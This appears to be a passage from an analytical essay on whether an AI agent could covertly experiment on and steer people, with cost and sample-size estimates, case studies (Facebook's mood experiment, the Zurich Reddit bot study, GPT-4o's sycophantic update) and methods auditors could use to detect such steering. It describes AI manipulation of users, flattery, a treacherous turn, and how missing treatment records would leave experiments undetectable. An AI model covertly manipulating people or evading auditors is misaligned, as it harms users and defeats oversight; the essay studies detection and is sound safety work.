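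Language models have since learned a great deal about people from text, which supports part of this argument. But records are prone to confounding, which matters most for small effects. Lewis and Rao give the example of an advert that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 from each extra sale. It breaks even if one viewer in 6,000 buys because of it. If the people who saw the advert were already one percentage point more likely to buy than everyone else, that gap would be 60 times as large as the effect. An AI studying the sales records would have to correct for the gap almost perfectly.

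*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that even very fast minds must sometimes wait for results. It argues that better thinking can reduce the waiting. An AI might find that old data already contain the answer, replace a slow test with a faster one, or run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel. It might also skip a test by choosing a plan that works whichever theory is right. The phone agent, for example, could use an opening that works both on people in a hurry and on people who want to talk.

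The supplement suggests that an AI could design a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that its biology experiments no longer depended on slow human lab workers. Removing humans works much less well in psychology, because they are what the agent wants to study. The agent could use a simulation as a faster substitute, but it would still have to check the simulation against real people.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, takes the opposite view from Sotala. He argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that for most tasks the necessary data don't exist. There is plenty of advice on how to negotiate, for example, but few complete records of negotiations and their results. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no relevant examples. Reed argues that simulation doesn't solve this either, because some preferences become known only when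 people face a real choice. He compares an AI trained only in a data centre to himself playing a complicated board game, where he plans his strategy for weeks and his opponents ruin it within minutes.

Reed warns readers that his claims are bombastic, and his subject is skill at everything, not just psychology. His argument seems weaker for ordinary conversation. He thinks language models do best when the text is the task itself, as with computer code, and the text is also the task itself when strangers argue on a forum. His argument is much stronger when the text omits the outcome, such as whether someone later changed their vote, or when the situation is new.

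Who is right depends partly on the size of the effect. In Vivalt's test, GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were about as accurate as experiments with 140 people per group. By the rule of 16, an experiment of that size can reliably detect effects of about 0.34 SD or more. Forecasts could therefore replace many experiments on large effects, but detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes 46 times as many people. Even for small effects, existing knowledge saves a lot of time by reducing the number of openings worth testing.

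### Prior knowledge and access to people

Comparing the blank agent, the reader and the fitted agent gives an idea of how much time this saves. No study has measured these times. The table gives rough estimates from the time formula, using the following assumptions:

- The agent wants to find an opening that is 0.05 SD better than its usual one, and such an opening is on its list.
- The fitted agent has 2 to 16 openings to test, the reader has 16 to 128, and the blank agent has about 1,000 to 16,000.
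- The openings are complete scripts, so each call can test only one. The agent tries each remaining opening on 1,600 people per round and then drops the worse half. If it has only two openings, it makes 6,400 calls with each.
- Results arrive ten minutes after a conversation starts, except in the last column.
- Repeated trials on one person count as independent, which is unrealistic.

| Agent | One person, 100 trials a day | 1,000 new people a day | 10 million conversations a day | 10 million a day, results after a month |
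|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 4–16 months | 2–7 weeks | 10–50 minutes | 1–4 months |
| Reader | 16 months–11 years | 7 weeks–13 months | 50 minutes–2 hours | 4–7 months |
| Blank | 90 years or more | 9–140 years | 10 hours–5 days | 10–14 months |

The number of openings is the least certain assumption, especially for the blank agent. An effect of 0.2 SD would take one-sixteenth as many trials, and one of 0.01 SD would take 25 times as many. Changing the number of trials would change the first two columns almost in proportion, but the last column much less, because most of that time is spent waiting.

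Each estimate also covers only finding a single better opening, which is a very small part of human psychology. But the large service could work on many questions at once. If each question needed 48,000 trials, as in the reader's easiest case, a thousand questions whose results are immediate would take about five days.

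## What would the experiments cost, and would anyone notice?

For an agent that already has an audience, experiments on people can cost very little, and the people in them may never notice. Facebook users learned about a 2012 experiment on their emotions from a journal article more than two years later. But when an update to GPT-4o made it flatter people, users complained within days. An *auditor* (whoever examines an agent's records for signs of experiments or steering) can detect much smaller effects than any participant can, but usually needs to know who received which treatment.

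### What the agent pays

The most visible cost is paying participants, which came to about $4,500 in Wehr and colleagues' study. At AUTO-PSYCH's rate of $1 for about 30 answers, the 12,800 trials needed to detect an effect of 0.05 SD would cost about $400. If each trial were a nine-minute conversation paid at the same hourly rate, the total would be about $33,000. A service would pay participants nothing if it ran the trials on users who already come for their own reasons.

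The agent also loses reward whenever it tries something worse than its usual action. Suppose opening A works on 50% of people and the agent tests a new opening that works on only 47.5%. By the rule of 16, the test takes 6,400 calls with the new opening, which lose the agent 160 yeses. More generally, if the success rates are close to one half and differ by Δ, the loss is about

(4/Δ²) × Δ = 4/Δ yeses.

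The agent therefore loses more yeses detecting a small difference than a large one, even though it loses fewer per call. It loses 40 yeses to detect a 10-point difference and 800 to detect a half-point difference.

Whether the losses from failed tests matter depends on the size of the audience. An agent that has ten million conversations a day would get 250,000 more yeses a day from an opening that is 2.5 percentage points better, enough to make up for more than 1,500 failed tests. With the same improvement, an agent that makes 100 calls a day would need 64 days to make up for one failed test.

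People may also leave, or become suspicious and behave differently. Suspicion means fewer people say yes, and it makes the results less useful. If 30% of people guess that they are in an experiment and stop responding to the treatment, the average effect falls by 30%, and the agent needs about twice as many people to detect it. If the suspicious people instead do the opposite of what the agent wants, the agent may draw the wrong conclusion about everybody else.

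The cost of legal reactions is harder to estimate. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that manipulate people. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A separate clause covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

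An opening that persuades a few more people to accept a free service probably wouldn't break this law, but one that pushed people in debt to borrow more might. The ban covers techniques that are meant to distort people's behavior and techniques that have that effect, so a company may not be able to excuse itself by saying that its agent found the technique on its own. But a fine would deter the agent itself only if its objective included money. If its objective were to get as many people as possible to say yes, the law would deter it only if breaking the law could get it switched off.

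### Facebook's week of missing posts

From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the news feeds of 689,003 people to see whether their moods would change (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). Some people saw fewer posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Two control groups missed a similar share of posts at random.

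Seeing fewer positive posts lowered the share of positive words in people's own posts by 0.1 percentage points, and seeing fewer negative posts lowered the share of negative words by 0.07 points. Both effects are about 0.02 standard deviations. Users who posted that week wrote about 200 words on average, so the larger effect comes to one fewer positive word for every five people, which nobody could have noticed in their own posts.

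The experiment also made people post less. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words, or six or seven fewer words each. This result would have mattered more to an agent rewarded for keeping people active, and it would have given the agent a reason to stop.

The public found out because the researchers published the study on 2 June 2014 and journalists picked it up at the end of the month. *Facebook researcher apologizes for toying with users’ emotions* (Lorenzetti, 2014) reported that by 30 June Kramer had apologised and conceded that the benefits of the research might not have justified the anxiety it caused. The Laboratorium (2014), a blog that collected the coverage, lists a report from 1 July that the UK's data regulator was looking into the experiment.

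In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma (2014), worried that Facebook might not have properly obtained consent or let people opt out. But he also noted that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the American rules on human research. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019), in *Unexpected expectations*, add that the backlash surprised the researchers, the journal and the company. They don't seem to have been hiding anything.

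### Four months on Reddit

In November 2024, a team from the University of Zurich began using AI to write comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Someone who changes their mind awards a "delta" to the comment responsible. The team's draft results, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), cover the period to March 2025. For each post, chance decided which of three kinds of comment the system would write:

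| Kind of comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Written from the post alone | 17% |
| Tailored to the poster's guessed age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| Written by a model trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Ordinary users' direct replies, for comparison | 3% |

The system commented on 1,061 posts, but the team discarded posts that were later deleted and analysed only 478. The team also didn't randomly assign which posts got replies from people and which from AI, so the comparison with ordinary users is weaker than the comparisons among the three kinds of AI comment. With about 160 posts in each group, the extra point for tailored comments could easily be due to chance, so neither the researchers nor anyone checking their data could tell whether tailoring helped.

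The comments didn't reveal that an AI had written them, and some told false personal stories. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the accounts sometimes posed as a rape victim, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The team states that no user ever raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. The Decoder reports a total of 1,783 comments, so if nobody objected to any of them, the true rate of objection was probably below one in 600 comments. However, the only evidence for this is the team's own statement, and users may have had suspicions that they never posted. According to a news report on Administrata, Reddit's automated spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the team's 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users. This didn't lead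 anyone to discover the experiment.

Instead, the researchers disclosed the experiment to the forum's moderators, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). The moderators then told the forum's 3.8 million members on 26 April 2025. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that they also complained to the university, which had approved the study, and that the university then formally warned the lead researcher. The university declined to block publication because it considered the insights important and the risks minimal. Reddit made "formal legal demands" against the researchers, according to 404 Media.

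The moderators objected to experimenting on people without asking them, not to all research on persuasion. They contrasted the Zurich study with one by OpenAI, which had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum without involving its members.

Some of the damage may also outlast the experiment. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University, quoted by Retraction Watch, asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. An agent that wanted only deltas would care about this loss of trust only if it expected to earn fewer deltas as a result.

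### Three days of flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that had been trained on user ratings. Nobody designed it as an experiment on users, but ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

Users noticed the flattery themselves, and some tested the model on purpose. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes one who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, which the model gave. An outsider can run this kind of test without access to the company's records.

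Before the launch, OpenAI ran what it calls "vibe checks", in which experts talk to a new model to catch problems that automated tests and comparisons between groups of users might miss (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some of these experts reported that the updated model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway (Futurism, *Flattening Flattery*). It relied on the tests and user comparisons, which had not shown the problem.

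The table compares what people noticed with what they had to be told.

| Case | What participants noticed | What the researchers or company disclosed | From the start to public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Apparently nothing | The whole experiment | 29 months |
| Zurich | Nothing, according to the team | The use of AI, the method and the accounts | 5 to 6 months |
| GPT-4o | The flattery | The new reward signal and the testers' doubts | Days |

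GPT-4o's users could compare its answers with those from a week earlier, whereas Facebook users couldn't see other people's feeds or the posts missing from their own. But even people who noticed GPT-4o's flattery couldn't have known from its answers that their own ratings had helped cause it.

We can't tell from these cases how often people notice, because all three became public. If another company ran an experiment that nobody noticed or disclosed, it wouldn't be in the table.

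### What an auditor can measure

If the agent has found a difference between two groups, an auditor who has the same outcomes and knows who received what can find it by making the same comparison, without relying on anyone's impressions. In the Facebook experiment, the fall in positive words was 5.63 standard errors from zero, almost three times the usual threshold of 1.96. Anyone with Facebook's records could have found this effect, even though it was invisible to all 689,003 users.

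But the auditor may not know what the agent was trying to change. Suppose there are 1,000 possible outcomes, such as what people buy, how long they stay and whom they talk to. With the usual correction for multiple comparisons, which lowers the threshold for each outcome to 0.05/1,000, a difference has to be at least 4.06 standard errors from zero. Adding 0.84 for 80% power, as before, gives

n = 2 × 4.9² / d² ≈ 48/d² people per group.

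This is only three times the 16/d² for a single outcome. The multiplier is small because raising the threshold from about two standard errors to about four makes a false alarm a thousand times less likely.

| Outcomes checked | Threshold, in standard errors | People per group | For an effect of 0.05 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 16/d² | 6,400 |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 48/d² | 19,200 |
| 1 million | 5.45 | 79/d² | 31,700 |

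An auditor checking 1,000 outcomes in the Facebook data would have found both of the main effects, which were 5.63 and 5.51 standard errors from zero. They would have missed a weaker one, that people who saw fewer positive posts used more negative words, because it was only 2.71 standard errors from zero. (The paper gives the size of this effect as 0.001 SD, but the other figures imply about 0.01, so it is probably a misprint.)

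An agent can still detect an effect that an auditor can't confirm. If the agent runs one experiment with 16/d² people per group and then stops, an auditor who checks 1,000 outcomes in those records has about a 10% chance of finding the effect. An agent that is only trying to get more people to say yes can also act on weaker evidence than an auditor, who risks making a false accusation.

The auditor can make up for this by combining many experiments. Suppose an agent compares pairs of openings that differ by 0.05 SD, with 570 people per opening. An auditor who tests one pair will detect the difference only about 13% of the time. If the auditor instead tests whether the differences across 100 such pairs are larger overall than chance would produce, the test will succeed about 98% of the time. An agent that runs many experiments therefore leaves much stronger evidence than an agent that runs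 one.

Even then, the auditor has shown only that some actions changed what people did. Companies routinely test product changes, and a useful reminder could get as many more people to say yes as a manipulative one. To tell them apart, the auditor has to look at what the agent did and whether it left people worse off.

### When the treatment records are missing

If half of people hear an opening that works 50% of the time and the rest hear one that works 52.5% of the time, 51.25% say yes overall. The total would be the same if everyone had heard a single opening that worked 51.25% of the time, so if there were no record of which opening each person heard, nobody could detect the experiment from the answers alone, however many calls were made.

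If people give ratings instead of answering yes or no, mixing the two groups makes the ratings slightly more spread out. With an effect of 0.05 SD, the variance (the square of the SD) rises by about 0.06%. Detecting that increase takes about 40 million people, compared with 12,800 when the treatment records exist. The auditor would also have to know exactly how spread out the ratings would have been without the experiment, which is unrealistic.

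Imperfect records are much better than none. If the auditor is right 80% of the time about which opening a person heard, the measured difference shrinks to 60% of the true one, and the auditor needs nearly three times as many people as with perfect records. At 60% accuracy, the auditor needs 25 times as many. For the phone agent, a recording of each call would be enough, because the auditor could listen to the opening. The Reddit comments were public, but people outside the team didn't know which accounts to examine.

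An auditor without treatment records can also compare people who used the agent with people who didn't, or the same people before and after an update. GPT-4o's users informally made the before-and-after comparison when they noticed that the model had changed. But these comparisons are prone to confounding, as in Gordon and colleagues' advertising data, so an auditor who relied on them could easily blame an agent for something it didn't cause.

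### An audit based on how people respond to rewards

*Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, on the website of the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes an audit that looks for signs that someone has arranged a person's rewards to steer them. The audit doesn't need a list of treatment groups. The paper studies two laboratory tasks similar to those Dezfouli and colleagues used. In one, people choose between two options, and in the other, they have to hold back a response.

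The method starts by fitting a neural network with only four internal units to a record of choices and rewards. The network keeps a running measure, L, of which way the person is leaning. If the same thing keeps happening, such as the person choosing an option and getting no reward, L settles at a fixed value, called an *attractor*.

In the choice task, the attractor for one unrewarded option was −0.24 under ordinary conditions and +1.11 when an AI agent controlled the rewards. If these values are the log odds of choosing that option, as the paper's units suggest, they correspond to choosing it about 44% and 75% of the time. Under the agent's schedule, people drifted towards an option that kept failing, when they would normally drift away from it.

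The audit would estimate this attractor for every user of a service and flag anyone whose value fell outside the normal range. An auditor could look for the pattern without knowing the agent's objective.

According to one of the work's two abstracts, the agent reshapes the "entire" pattern of attractors. In the other, George and colleagues report that it changes only specific parts. The second description fits the data better, because the attractors for rewarded choices in the choice task didn't shift significantly.

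The paper also claims to predict who is susceptible before any manipulation begins. A person's attractor under ordinary conditions correlated at −0.60 with their susceptibility, so it accounted for about 36% of the variation in susceptibility. The people who resisted, coincidentally also 36% of the total, started out almost indifferent between the options.

This prediction may be less impressive than it looks. The slope of the relationship was −0.86. If susceptibility means how far someone's attractor moved, then everyone ending up in about the same place would produce a slope close to −1, because people who started further away would have further to move, even if they were no more suggestible than anyone else. A good test would be to predict who will be steered in a different task.

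George and colleagues call the audit deployable, but both abstracts report results only from the laboratory tasks. A real service would pose at least two new problems. The normal range has to come from people nobody is steering, and a commercial service may not have any. A change in prices or in a person's life could also move the attractor.

False alarms would be common if the agent steered only a few people. Suppose a service has a million users, and an agent targets the most vulnerable 2%, as Williams and colleagues' models did with simulated users. If the audit flags the most unusual 5% of unsteered users, it will raise 49,000 false alarms and correctly flag at most 20,000 people. That could still justify a closer look at the service, but it wouldn't be enough to tell any one person that an agent had steered them.

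### Would early mistakes give the agent away?

All these audits depend on someone having a reason to look. One hope is that an agent still learning about people will make obvious mistakes that give an early warning.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, argued in 2016 that an AI with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because a web of lies quickly becomes complicated. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* quotes this argument and gives the usual name for his scenario, the *sordid stumble*, in which an AI that lacks good values tries to deceive people before it is good at deception, and they catch it. Goertzel's main claim, in *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, is that an AI taught human values through experience while its intelligence grows will probably adopt them genuinely.

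The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects less warning. In a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he describes a *treacherous turn*. While an AI is weak, it cooperates, and it cooperates better as it gets smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Once it is too strong to stop, it starts pursuing its own goals. On this view, years of good behaviour are poor evidence of safety, because an AI with bad goals would behave the same way.

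An AI can make a treacherous turn without deceiving anyone at the start. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first, it can do this only by being helpful and making money, so it does. Later, it discovers that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the same goal better.

An agent that doesn't know what people find suspicious can learn it from them only by sometimes making them suspicious. If one trial in 10,000 led to a complaint, the 12,800 trials for a single comparison would have a 72% chance of producing at least one complaint. An agent that started with no knowledge of people would need many more trials than that. But a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about what makes people suspicious, so it could avoid most of the mistakes that such an agent would have to learn from.

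None of the three public cases is a clean test, because none involved an AI known to be pursuing its own plan.

Facebook's experiment is mainly evidence that people can be affected without noticing. People designed it and chose to publish the results, so it provides little evidence about what an AI would reveal by accident.

The Zurich case is some evidence against expecting an agent to make mistakes that people notice. AI-written comments with invented life stories appeared for months, apparently without any user questioning whether a person had written them. However, a researcher reviewed every comment before it was posted and may have removed the clumsiest. Spam filters blocked most of the accounts, but that isn't much of a warning if people assume the accounts were ordinary spam.

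GPT-4o looks most like a stumble. The model had learned to please people and overdid it, and OpenAI rolled back the update within days. But there is no evidence that the model was trying to hide anything, so users caught a side effect of training rather than a failed deception. Milder flattery might have lasted much longer. The case also resembles Bostrom's example of the sponsor, because a system rewarded for pleasing people found a way to do it that its designers didn't want. It wasn't a treacherous turn, because the model hadn't waited for an opportunity or become too powerful to stop.

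Good behaviour before a treacherous turn can't settle the dispute either, because both sides also expect it from an AI with good values. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* describes a July 2026 study of a similar problem in language models. A model that wants its grader's approval will behave exactly like one that wants to do the task properly, as long as the grader rewards doing it properly. The researchers therefore trained models on invented documents that changed the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards, so that the two motives would lead to different behaviour. Experimenting on the model in this way can reveal a motive that wouldn't show up in years of ordinary records, provided the researchers think of the right belief to change.
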